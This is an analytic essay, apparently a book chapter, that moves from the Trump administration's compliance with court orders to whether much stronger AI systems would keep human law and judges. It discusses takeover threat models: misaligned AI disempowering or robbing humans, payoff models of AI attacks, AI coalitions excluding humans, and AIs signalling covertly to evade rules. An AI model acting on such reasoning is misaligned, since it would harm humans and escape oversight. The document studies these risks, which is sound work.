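The Chicago judge had asked the law professor William Baude whether she could appoint an outside lawyer to prosecute federal officials for contempt. He advised on 30 November that she could, and that the administration could not dismiss the lawyer. But RadarOnline's *Trump Administration Under Fire Over Attempt to Control Prosecutions* (2026) reports that he found only two recent cases in which such lawyers had pursued federal officials, and neither led to a trial.

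The flights are the nearest thing to open defiance in these two years. If Reuveni is right, the argument about the wording was a cover for a decision to disobey. Even so, the administration said that it had obeyed.

In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from deporting Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, where gangs had threatened him. The government deported him there anyway in March 2025. It admitted the error but resisted bringing him back. In April the Supreme Court held that a trial judge had properly ordered the government to "facilitate" his release. Senior officials kept saying that he would never return, but in June the government brought him back to face criminal charges in Tennessee.

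Baude, Bray and Levy (2026), in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, doubt that the charges are legitimate but find it striking that the government eventually did what the courts had told it to do. The charges may have made that easier, because officials could present his return as a prosecution rather than a defeat. In September 2026 the administration was still threatening to deport him, according to *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), an article in the advocacy outlet Balls & Strikes.

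### Thousands of small orders

Most of the violations that judges recorded in 2026 involved people few voters had heard of. The administration had adopted a new reading of immigration law that kept many more people in detention, and detainees petitioned for habeas corpus in response. Federal trial courts had received fewer than 500 such petitions in 2024. Law360's *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift* counts 13,184 active cases on 2 February 2026 and reports that the vast majority of judges had so far rejected the administration's reading.

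Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, kept a list of court orders the government had violated in his district. Kocher's *The Soft Suspension of Habeas Corpus* reports that the first version, from late January, had 96 violations in 74 cases. Schiltz had compiled it quickly, and some of it was wrong. In February he cut the list to 66 cases and added 77 new ones, Reason (2026) reports. The corrected total was 210 violations in 143 cases.

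One of the Minnesota cases shows that threatening an official with contempt could get the government to comply. Schiltz ordered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to give a detainee a bond hearing or release him within seven days, and ICE did neither. Schiltz then ordered the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in person and explain why he should not be held in contempt. The government released the man within hours.

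Other violations look like disorder. On 25 September 2026, Stephanie Gallagher, a federal judge appointed by Trump, held the administration in contempt for the second time in the same lawsuit. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the government had sent a 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders, and that it was the second time it had removed him. Officials blamed "communication errors" and said they had learned of the removal from an email from opposing lawyers. Gallagher ordered them to bring him back.

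Another Trump appointee, Jason Pulliam of Texas, reached a milder conclusion in December 2026 about officials who had deported a man to Honduras despite Pulliam's order. The officials said they had thought the deportation was allowed because an immigration appeals board had rejected the man's appeal. Pulliam said he would have lifted his order if they had asked. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*, he called their explanation "weak and self-serving" but accepted that nobody had meant to disobey him. He did not pursue contempt, though the man was still abroad, but he warned that judges might eventually treat repeated mistakes as knowing violations.

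In Colorado, officials deliberately evaded court orders. A judge ordered ICE to release Ramon Quintero Alvarez, who had lived in the United States for more than thirty years. On 27 October 2026, officers gave him his belongings, let him walk outside, and arrested him again moments later. RadarOnline's *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy* (2026), a tabloid report that quotes the ruling, reports about 18 such re-arrests. One official testified that she thought a brief release satisfied the order. Judge Charlotte Sweeney ruled on 18 November that officials had been in contempt, but she imposed no further sanction because they had stopped the practice by 9 November and issued instructions to free the people held under it.

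Delay is easier to defend in court. In June 2026 a judge ordered the Justice Department to start reviewing foreign-language documents from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein by 2 July. The department missed the deadline. In September the judge called contempt premature and set a new date, which he then suspended so that the department could ask for a stay. An appeals court refused the stay on 28 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026). By then the department had contested the order for nearly four months, though some of that delay came from legal steps that any litigant may take.

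Parrillo (2019) found in a large collection of court dockets that lack of information is the main problem for judges trying to tell whether an agency is evading an order or has real difficulty complying. The agency controls most of the evidence.

### The government's side

A Justice Department official wrote in July 2025 that the administration had "always complied with all court orders". A White House spokeswoman quoted by Sentinel Colorado promised that it would keep complying with "lawful" rulings and said that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones.

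The Supreme Court has sided with the government against trial judges in several cases. One trial judge ruled that officials had violated his order to give people a meaningful chance to challenge their deportation, and the Supreme Court then declared that ruling unenforceable. The Court also let the Pentagon enforce its ban on transgender troops after a trial judge had blocked it. An appeals court ruled against the ban in 2026 but protected only current service members who had sued, 27 people by their lawyers' count (WPXI, *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops*). In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges had probably exceeded their power by blocking policies for people who were not part of a lawsuit. The law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that the lower courts are the ones defying the Supreme Court.

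Even so, a court order binds an agency until a higher court suspends it, and a promise to obey "lawful" rulings could imply that the administration may decide for itself which rulings are lawful.

Overload explains more of the immigration cases. The Daily Beast counted 66 immigration-related habeas petitions in January 2025 and 6,621 in January 2026. An agency that receives thousands of individual orders, many with deadlines of a few days, will miss some even if everyone is trying to comply. But the administration created much of this caseload by keeping its detention policy after most judges had rejected it. Keeping the policy was not disobedience. Parrillo notes that agencies regularly stick to their own reading of a law in cases where no order binds them, and that this practice has a good claim to be legitimate. Still, an agency that chooses to keep a policy after losing thousands of individual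 cases over it has to be able to carry out the judgments.

### What to divide by

None of these counts gives a compliance rate. By July 2025, The Washington Post had found that the administration faced accusations of defying or frustrating court oversight in 57 of 165 lawsuits it had lost, or 35%. But these are accusations, and one lawsuit can produce many orders. Baude and colleagues think the accusations are generally right, though they regard some as matters of interpretation.

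The later counts are larger, but there is no matching total from which to calculate a rate. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* lists at least 740 immigration habeas cases in which courts were concerned about noncompliance, and 34 cases of other kinds. Mother Jones (2026) cites a count of more than 24,400 habeas lawsuits since January 2025. Dividing 740 by 24,400 gives 3%, but this is a poor estimate of how often the government disobeys orders, because many of those lawsuits had not produced an order that anyone could violate, and the 740 include only noncompliance that somebody recorded. Minnesota's record looks worse partly because its chief judge counted violations there. Pompilio, who maintains a national database, writes in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that much about the frequency of violations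 is unknown.

A proper violation rate would divide the number of orders the government violated by the number that required it to do something by a certain date and that no higher court had suspended. Schiltz's list of 210 violations in Minnesota covers only the violations, so the second number has to be hypothetical. If each violation involved a different order, the rate would be 10% with 2,100 such orders and 50% with 420.

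The rate should also be broken down by what was at stake in each order. Releasing someone two days late counts as one violation, and so does deporting someone to a country where he may be killed. Balls & Strikes cites a database that records at least 11 deportations in violation of court orders in the year to April 2026. It also cites Politico's figure of more than 170 illegal deportations, but that figure includes people whom no court order protected.

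Even a perfect count would miss the orders judges withhold. In 1942 Attorney General Francis Biddle told two Supreme Court justices he feared that President Franklin Roosevelt would execute captured Nazi saboteurs whatever the Court decided. The Court did not stop their military trial, so Roosevelt had no order to disobey.

### Where obedience held

The government has obeyed some of the most important rulings against it. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings of his conversations. He complied and had to resign soon afterwards. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's broadest tariffs did not authorise them. Trump attacked the justices, but the government stopped collecting those tariffs and imposed others under a different statute, which reduced what it lost by obeying. In the *CASA* case, the government's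 lawyer had promised, in answer to five justices, that it would respect the Supreme Court's judgments and opinions. Baude and colleagues call this perhaps the broadest formal concession of its kind the executive has ever made.

The realist explanation explains the lack of penalties well. The executive controls the prosecutors and marshals, and after twenty months Boasberg's inquiry had not produced one day of testimony. But a realist would also expect a president with that control to refuse when a ruling threatened something he cared about. Trump had made tariffs the centre of his economic policy and his party controlled Congress, yet he gave up the tariffs in the form the Court had rejected.

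Coordination helps explain the tariff case. A president who kept collecting would have needed thousands of customs officers to take money that importers expected the courts to return. Coordination explains much less about the detainees, who had no way to make a fight hard for the government. In the flights case, appeals judges contradicted Boasberg so often that his order never gave officials a clear signal to act on.

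The explanation based on public belief in courts fits the overall pattern best, especially in Vanberg's version. The government obeyed clear, famous Supreme Court rulings, and it disobeyed most often when the orders were obscure and came from trial judges. The flights were as visible as any of these disputes, but publicity may have helped Boasberg little, because most Republicans in the poll O'Donohue cites wanted deportations to continue despite a court order.

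Overload is a serious alternative to this explanation, because famous rulings are also few and an agency can easily keep track of them. The Lyons case helps to distinguish the two explanations. ICE had missed its deadline for an unknown detainee, yet it released him within hours once its acting director faced questions in court. An overloaded agency has to choose which orders to carry out first, and ICE chose the one that threatened a named official. Voters had very little to do with that choice, which seems to have come more from the personal fear of contempt that Parrillo described.

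That fear has probably weakened among senior officials. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, welcomed the April 2026 ruling against Boasberg as the end of a "campaign" against his department's lawyers. An official whose superior reacts that way has less reason to be ashamed of a contempt finding. The fear still seems to restrain lower-level officials. The ICE officials in Colorado gave up their re-arrests within two weeks, while a judge was questioning them under oath.

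## The case that stronger AI systems would keep a human referee

The officials in Colorado who stopped re-arresting people had careers and reputations that a contempt finding could damage, but an AI system far stronger than any human might have neither. Several writers still argue that such systems would have their own reasons to keep a legal system that also protected humans. Many of these reasons concern the dangers that strong AI systems would face from one another.

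### Hanson's retirees

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson questioned on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the common view that future robots must above all have the right values. He compared robots to the people of a country one might move to. A newcomer wants to prosper there and be safe from theft and violence, and cares much less about how its people answer surveys about values. Once robots were vastly more capable than humans, humans would be like people choosing where to retire. With few skills to sell, they would mainly need neighbours who respected their property.

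Hanson expected humans to do well if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. Robots could scrap a separate law for humans without disturbing their own affairs, but if they tampered with a shared law, they would be changing rules that also protected them.

Hanson's readers asked why the robots would not exterminate everyone. He replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which quotes his 1994 essay about uploads, human minds running on computers. Short people could in principle revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because blond people might be killed next week, and nobody knows where the killing would stop.

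Any group that wanted to destroy another would first have to organise, which takes effort. Success would make the next attack easier to organise, so every survivor would have more to fear. Victims who are well integrated into society are especially hard to attack. They hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest other victims instead. Their disappearance also disrupts their dealings with everyone else. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate the retired.

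Law can be thought of here as a standing commitment by those who hold most of the power in a society to take the victim's side. Anyone who attacks a weak party then has to face everyone else, whereas without that commitment the strongest coalition would take what it wants until a stronger one forms. An attacker can escape this only by winning over a majority at about the same time. Anyone the attacker approaches may report the plot, and that risk grows with each additional ally sought.

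The relevant majority is a majority of power, so humans could be safe with almost no power, as long as the AI systems holding the rest could not organise against them.

The comparison with retirees is too favorable to humans, though. Retirees are other people's parents, and most workers expect to retire one day, while no AI system will become human. Human societies may also hold together partly because people feel compassion and tend to conform, and AI systems might do neither. The fear of being next doesn't always protect a minority, either. Few of the white Georgians who took Cherokee land had reason to fear being next, because the line between the two groups was so clear.

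### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about ownership in *The case for AI property rights*. He estimates Alaska's wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking everything would destroy trust in property across the country, and people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing.

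He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the example doesn't show how much of the collapse the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people whose work the country needed. Robbing humans who produced nothing would not directly reduce output, so the damage would have to come from a change in how AI systems expected one another to behave.

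Assadi thinks that if a coalition of AI systems took everything humans owned, each member would wonder whether it might be next. He describes secure property as a focal point that does not depend on affection, military balance, shared values or even trade. Even if humans lived entirely off their investments, robbing them would put the robbers' own property at risk.

This gives an AI system a reason to hold back only if it owns something, so Assadi wants the law to let AI systems own property. He thinks the incentive would work even on many misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers and users did not intend and would not accept. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a system whose only goal is to get more paperclips. If it could not win a revolution alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them.

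Assadi also argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake even for the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars with them grew worse. But that harm came later and fell largely on other people. The settlers who wanted the land got it, and white Americans' property stayed as secure as before.

### What an AI system would weigh

Hanson and Assadi both argue in words, but their reasoning comes down to a comparison. An AI system stays out of an attack on humans when

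s × H < e × W + k

Here H is everything humans hold and s is the share of it that the system would receive. On the other side, e is the added chance that the others will later exclude the system too, W is the system's own holdings, and k is what the system would lose in the conflict itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equally strong AI systems hold 9 units of wealth each and humans hold 10 units between them. If the ten systems divide the humans' wealth equally, each gains 1 unit. Suppose the attack also raises each system's chance of later exclusion by 10 percentage points. Its expected loss from exclusion is 0.1 × 9, or 0.9 units. If it loses another 0.3 units in the conflict, its total expected loss is 1.2 units, which is more than it gains, so it does better not to attack. With the same loss from conflict, any added chance of exclusion above about 8 percentage points would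 deter it.

Being poor compared with the AI systems would help protect humans, because each system would have less to gain by robbing them and more to lose.

However, the comparison leaves out the gains from later attacks. A system that joins the attack may become a later victim, but it may also share in robbing later victims. If each of the ten is equally likely to be next, these gains and losses cancel out on average, because the other nine gain whatever the victim loses. The fear of exclusion then deters only systems that would give up a likely small gain to avoid a small chance of ruin, or that expect later attacks to destroy a lot of wealth.

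A paperclip maximiser that valued its millionth paperclip as much as its first would accept such a gamble. Assadi's case for deterring it has to rest on his claim that the economy would suffer badly once property was insecure. That claim is plausible for an economy of many traders who need one another's investment, but nobody has tested it on AI systems.

### Trade instead of war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies on the value of trade more than on the fear of being next. It begins with present law, under which AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company that finds its system misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it, and police and courts will back the company. A capable system therefore has a reason to disempower humans first, and humans who realise this have a reason to act before it does.

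Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. They count shutting down or retraining an AI system as an attack. The AI side's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans ignore | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would survive to enforce it, as Salib pointed out in episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast.

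A court can enforce small contracts, though, because it will still be there after someone breaks one. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, a side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack at the start, and it can keep trading.

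The numbers are only illustrative, but the model also values a gain in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges. But if the discounting is strong enough, no number of exchanges is worth more than a surprise attack. For example, if each exchange is worth 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack is worth.

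With these payoffs, a party would prefer trade only if it valued each exchange at more than 99.94% of the one before. At one exchange a day, that means valuing a gain a year away at more than about 80% of the same gain today. The chance of trade breaking down makes future exchanges worth less, just as impatience does. Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee a date when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then and have reason to start it now.

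Even if both sides do best by trading, each needs to expect the other to trade. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by signalling that humans meant to cooperate. Such a signal would work like a focal point, by leading each side to expect the other to trade.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities in which those with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both studies each side had something the other could use. Assadi points out that Salib and Goldstein assume AI systems will want to buy human labour.

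Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. Humans could sell land and machines for a while, but once they had sold what AI systems wanted, peace would depend on human work. They think that work could keep its value even if AI systems became better at every task. Suppose computer chips were the scarcest thing an AI system needed. It might pay humans, who don't need those chips to live, to maintain its servers. The system could do the job better itself, but hiring humans would free its chips for something more valuable.

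If energy were the scarcest resource, humans would compete with the AI system for it, because keeping humans alive takes energy. The AI system would then do better to take the power supply and let them starve. Wages could also fall too low for humans to live on, even while they still had some work to offer. Salib agreed with Filan that nothing guaranteed any particular wage. Assadi's argument avoids these problems because it does not depend on humans being useful.

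The model also treats all AI systems as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic, because copies of one system could share a goal and coordinate. But a single player has no rival AI systems to fear or settle disputes with. The model may explain why AI systems would keep a court for contracts with humans, but not why they would want one for disputes among themselves.

### From law to human judges

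Hanson wants a shared law, Assadi wants secure property, and Salib and Goldstein want contracts that a court will enforce. None of them sets out to defend human judges. AI systems could provide all three, and respect every human's savings, even if they replaced every human judge with an AI system.

The case for human judges is therefore inferred from this work, and is less secure than the case for law. Human courts would have the advantage of already being established. Until the AI systems agreed on other judges, a human ruling might be the only outcome each system expected the others to accept. Systems that had grown rich under human courts might also worry about what else would change if the judges were replaced.

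This advantage might not last long. Several governments needed only about a year to arrange a substitute for the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

A weak judge also cannot seize what the parties are fighting over. An AI system strong enough to impose its judgments on the others could also rob them, so each might prefer a judge without force. Argentina and Chile could accept the Pope's mediation in 1979 partly because he would not take the disputed islands for himself.

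But a human judge too weak to harm the parties would still be vulnerable to them. A much stronger system might threaten, bribe or deceive the judge, and a rival that suspected this would have no reason to accept the ruling.

A human judge might also fail to understand the dispute. Filan suggested to Salib that some tasks might be so hard to explain to humans that AI systems would not find it worthwhile to hire them, and the same might be true of explaining a case. If both parties only wanted to avoid a fight, a badly reasoned ruling might still work, since even a random spinner influenced the players in McAdams and Nadler's experiment. But parties who have to predict future rulings, like the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, need a judge who understands the dispute.

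Rivals might distrust a judge that either of them had built, and Assadi warns that one party could hide a back door even in an AI system they had built together. Two AI systems in a dispute would not have built a human judge, which is probably the best reason for them to prefer one. That does not make the judge neutral, because humans might depend on one of the systems for their income or safety. In a dispute between AI systems and humans, the judge would belong to one of the sides.

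Salib and Goldstein add that property would give courts leverage over AI systems. An AI system that already expects humans to switch it off has nothing more to lose by disobeying. Once it has money and access to markets, a court can take away some of either, and can take only a little for a small violation. Salib compares such a system to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who puts up with many laws because the markets that come with them are worth so much to him.

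If AI systems ran the banks, a human court would still need their backing to collect a fine, much as a federal judge needs the marshals to make an arrest. The court could then penalize one AI system if the others were willing to punish it, but not all of them together.

### What has to be true first

These arguments depend on conditions, and Hanson's are hard to meet. He expects humans to be safe as long as robots stay well integrated into society and gain power gradually and peacefully, respecting existing law at every step.

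There must also be many AI systems of roughly similar power. A system stronger than all the others combined does not need allies. Even without such a system, three that together held half the world's power could plot far more easily than millions could. How power is divided matters more than the number of systems, and the division can change, as it did among Iceland's chieftains.

Assadi thinks a sudden leap by one system is unlikely, though his reasons are partly guesswork. Such a leap could happen if AI systems improved their own software and each improvement sped up the next. Whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fades if it is below. Assadi thinks the number for recent AI progress is about as likely to be above one as below it.

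But that progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In a rapid leap, the supply of chips would be fixed and the AI systems would have to produce their own data, so he puts the chance of such a leap at 5% to 10%. He calls the estimates extremely noisy, and he based his view on the evidence he had in January 2026.

Gradual change matters to Assadi because it would give AI systems time to acquire property and make contracts under human law. He expects a long period in which humans and AI systems work in the same organisations. By the time human labour was worthless, the AI systems would have arranged their own affairs around rules inherited from humans. He compares the result to an economy in which Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach respect each other's property, although Amazon is far better organised.

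His historical comparisons support the condition but offer less reassurance. He finds that conquerors, even the Mongols and the British in India, usually left the conquered some of their property. The worst case he describes is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a small population with far simpler technology. The Europeans killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and removed the survivors to a penal colony.

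The last condition is that no clear line should divide humans from AI systems. With such a line, each AI system could expect the others to join an attack on humans and the attacks to stop there. In the exclusion calculation, its own added chance of being the next target would fall towards zero. Hanson warned in 1994 against heavy special taxes on uploads and against treating them as property. Assadi adds that denying AI systems any rights will give them an obvious reason to band together as AI systems.

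Salib and Goldstein would keep part of that line. They want AI systems to have contract and property rights, but no right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely, or to have the full privacy that humans enjoy. They have sensible reasons, since a system that could multiply in secret might soon have no need to trade with anyone. But the restrictions would also give every AI system a grievance that no human shared.

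A rule that only humans may judge would divide the two groups in the same way. Courts with both human and AI judges would make that division less sharp, but humans would no longer be the referees once the AI judges could outvote them.

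## The case that stronger AI systems would do without one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that powerful AI systems might well need to settle disputes with one another, but see no reason why humans would be involved. They make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree with Hanson and Assadi mainly about how many powerful AI systems there would be, how well those systems could check one another's intentions, and whether they would see humans as an obvious group to exclude.

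The book's larger thesis is that building a superhuman AI system with present methods would cause human extinction. Lawfare's review calls this unproven, partly because the book does not settle whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The argument about law can hold without that thesis, because it concerns what AI systems would do if they were already strong enough to ignore humans.

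### How many AI systems there would be

Yudkowsky and Soares first doubt that there would be several AI systems to referee among. One system might make a breakthrough and use its lead to dominate every possible rival. Several systems might instead build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge directly to avoid fighting. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether any of this would happen, and that a plan that needs rival AI systems therefore has a problem from the start.

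One proposed definition treats any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as one AI, so a million copies working towards the same end count as one. This definition is sensible for studying courts, because copies that want the same outcome have little reason to sue one another.

If all copies of a model count as one mind, there might be very few stronger AI systems. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest models. About ten minds would then make almost all the decisions.

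Ten systems are enough for disputes, but Hanson's argument is weaker with so few, because it relies on the risk that any ally a plotter approaches may report the plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each one reports it 5% of the time. If ten equally strong systems hold all the power, a plotter needs five allies for a majority and has a 77% chance of recruiting them in secret. With a hundred systems, it needs fifty allies, and the chance falls below 8%.

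*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future under one AI system with a long period of many systems of roughly equal power, and notes that until recently most discussion assumed the first. The arguments from Hanson and Assadi depend on the second scenario.

### Settling disputes without a judge

If several AI systems did remain, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to agree on who owns what and to leave one another's property alone. The systems would not need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to defend it.

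Two AI systems may be able to settle a dispute without a judge. Suppose two equally strong systems want the same 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each would get 40 on average by fighting. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war, and an equal split is an obvious one to agree on.

The bargain is harder to reach if both sides are overconfident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 56 units, and no division of 100 units gives both that much. A referee who investigated their real strength might prevent a war, and Ginsburg and McAdams think this is one of the ways international tribunals help. But two systems that could examine each other's capabilities would not need the referee.

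Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds and check whether a promise was honest. Humans rely on courts partly because they can't do this. Research on simple programs gives some idea of how it could work. A program that can read another's code may be able to prove that the other will cooperate in return, and can then cooperate safely even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would normally do better by cheating.

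Present AI systems are much harder to read than those programs. They are neural networks, made up of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and a rival that obtained all the numbers would still not know what the system intended. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that current methods can pick out individual features inside large models but cannot explain the models' decisions. A system that let a rival inspect it might also expose its weaknesses. The rival would also need to be sure that the system it inspected was the one that would carry out the bargain, and that no other copy was hidden.

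Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to find ways to reach agreements even if inspecting each other is hard. The systems could redesign themselves so that others could read them, which might be worth a lot of effort because it would make many new agreements possible. Two systems could also supervise the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not join such a deal because they could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

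Redesign would not rule out a hidden copy, and Assadi's worry about back doors applies to the jointly built system. Still, the rivals would only need an AI judge harder to fool or threaten than a human one. Building one may be easy for systems far stronger than humans but too hard for systems only a little stronger. A human court would then be most useful early on, before the parties learned to build a replacement.

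### Hens, mice and an infant king

Assadi expects an AI system that robbed humans to frighten other AI systems, since it might rob them next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a farmer's neighbours don't think he is a thief for taking eggs from his hens, because they know he treats hens and people differently. An AI system could ignore human property but scrupulously respect that of other AI systems, which would then have no reason to be alarmed.

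Mutual inspection would make it safer for AI systems to exclude humans in this way, because each could check that the others meant to exclude only humans. So if AI systems became good at verifying one another, they would have less use for a human judge and less reason to protect humans.

Unlike hens, humans can make contracts and sue. This might matter, because an AI system's title to a data centre could depend on a human having validly sold it. If other AI systems declared that humans had never owned anything, that title would be in doubt. But they could avoid this problem by honouring every past sale while refusing to recognise what humans still owned.

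Many human societies protect people who cannot defend themselves. An infant can inherit a house, and an adult with severe dementia can still own one. But these people have relatives who care about them, and an AI system might not care about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that until fairly recently people often ignored the property rights of other cultures, and that animals have almost no legal protection except where humans happen to care about them. Property rights have since spread to more people, so the strong do sometimes stop excluding the weak. However, excluded peoples often fought back or found allies among the strong, and humans might be unable to do either with stronger AI systems.

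Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. The mice decide by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power, though nobody could predict when or how this would happen.

Mice cannot understand a dispute or notice that someone has ignored them, so the comparison makes the human position look worse than it would be. England in 1422 is a closer case in some ways. Henry VI became king at nine months old, and the nobles, who could easily have removed him, kept him on the throne. Replacing him would have meant fighting over who came next. He was useful to them as a focal point even though he could not speak.

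But a council governed in the infant king's name until he was nearly sixteen. Human judges might likewise keep their positions among stronger AI systems by signing rulings that AI systems had written. This would fit the prediction that the mice could keep their legal position and still lose all their power.

### Checks and balances that leave humans out

Some writers hope to protect humans by having AI systems restrain one another. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter about living with AI, takes the United States Constitution as a model. The framers did not trust any official to be good, so they divided power among institutions with conflicting aims. The chapter proposes a similar framework for many specialised AI systems, each a small player that needs the others' cooperation. Each system would then have an interest in defending the framework, whatever its own goals.

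Careful checks on one another might keep the peace among AI systems and still do nothing for humans. The systems could act towards humans like a government with no checks on it. They would probably cooperate more easily among themselves, since they could exchange information faster and in more detail than human language allows.

The Constitution's history supports this worry. In the 1830s Congress, the president, the courts and the states restrained one another fairly well, but the Cherokee still lost their land, under a removal treaty the Senate ratified by the procedure the Constitution prescribes. The separation of powers protected the people these institutions answered to, and the Cherokee had no vote in choosing who ran them.

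The Foresight Institute wants all interactions to be voluntary, and its chapter argues that voluntary cooperation leaves each party better off by its own standards. But a rule against force protects humans only if someone strong has a reason to apply it to them. The chapter also concedes that AI systems can already communicate covertly. In an experiment it describes, an AI system forbidden to reveal inside information about a company talked about clouds on the horizon instead, and another AI system correctly took this as a warning about the company.

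### Soldiers and officials

Existing human courts would also lose much of what supports them. Governments now need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this makes even a dictatorship depend on its population in two ways. A government cannot treat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse an order. Both restraints weaken if AI systems carry out the orders instead.

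*Liberty by Design* makes the same point about institutions in general. Companies, governments and armies fail if their staff walk away, so the staff always hold some power, but automation could leave all of it with the leaders. As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

Automation would undermine Morrison and Pildes's argument that a defiant president needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a president needs ten officials to break a court order, each has a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that somebody refuses is 89%. If ten copies of one AI system replace the officials, and the copies have the same 20% chance of refusing but all decide alike, the chance falls to 20%. When the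 copies do refuse, though, all ten refuse, which almost never happens with independent humans.

Engineers might give courts stronger support than they have ever had by building AI systems that refuse orders a judge has forbidden. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. But the court would then depend on whoever trained the systems, and on the training having worked. If the systems were misaligned and disobeyed a ruling, the judge would be asking them to enforce it against themselves.

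### Voters

The public's power over governments also depends partly on what the public supplies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive because they needed taxes, an educated workforce and motivated soldiers. If AI systems provided all these, citizens could still vote and protest, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. This would shrink L, Vanberg's term for the political loss a government suffers when the public sides with the court. If L reached zero, the government would have nothing to fear from defying the court, however many people noticed and objected. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they could put pressure on it.

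Their example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money generously on citizens who have little say in how they are ruled. Humans might likewise be comfortable but unable to make anyone obey a court.

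*Position* recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The money could support people who lost their jobs, but a state funded mainly by the tax would depend on AI systems for its revenue, which is the condition the paper warns against.

Norway is a more hopeful example. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions can outlast some of the economic conditions that helped to create them. But Norway still relies on its citizens to pay taxes, work in the ministries and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens for anything.

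If an AI system disobeyed a ruling, voters could not remove it from office as they could a government. They could put pressure on it by refusing to buy from it or work for it, as in Salib and Goldstein's trading model, but this would work only while their money or labour was useful to it.

### Judges who cannot follow the case

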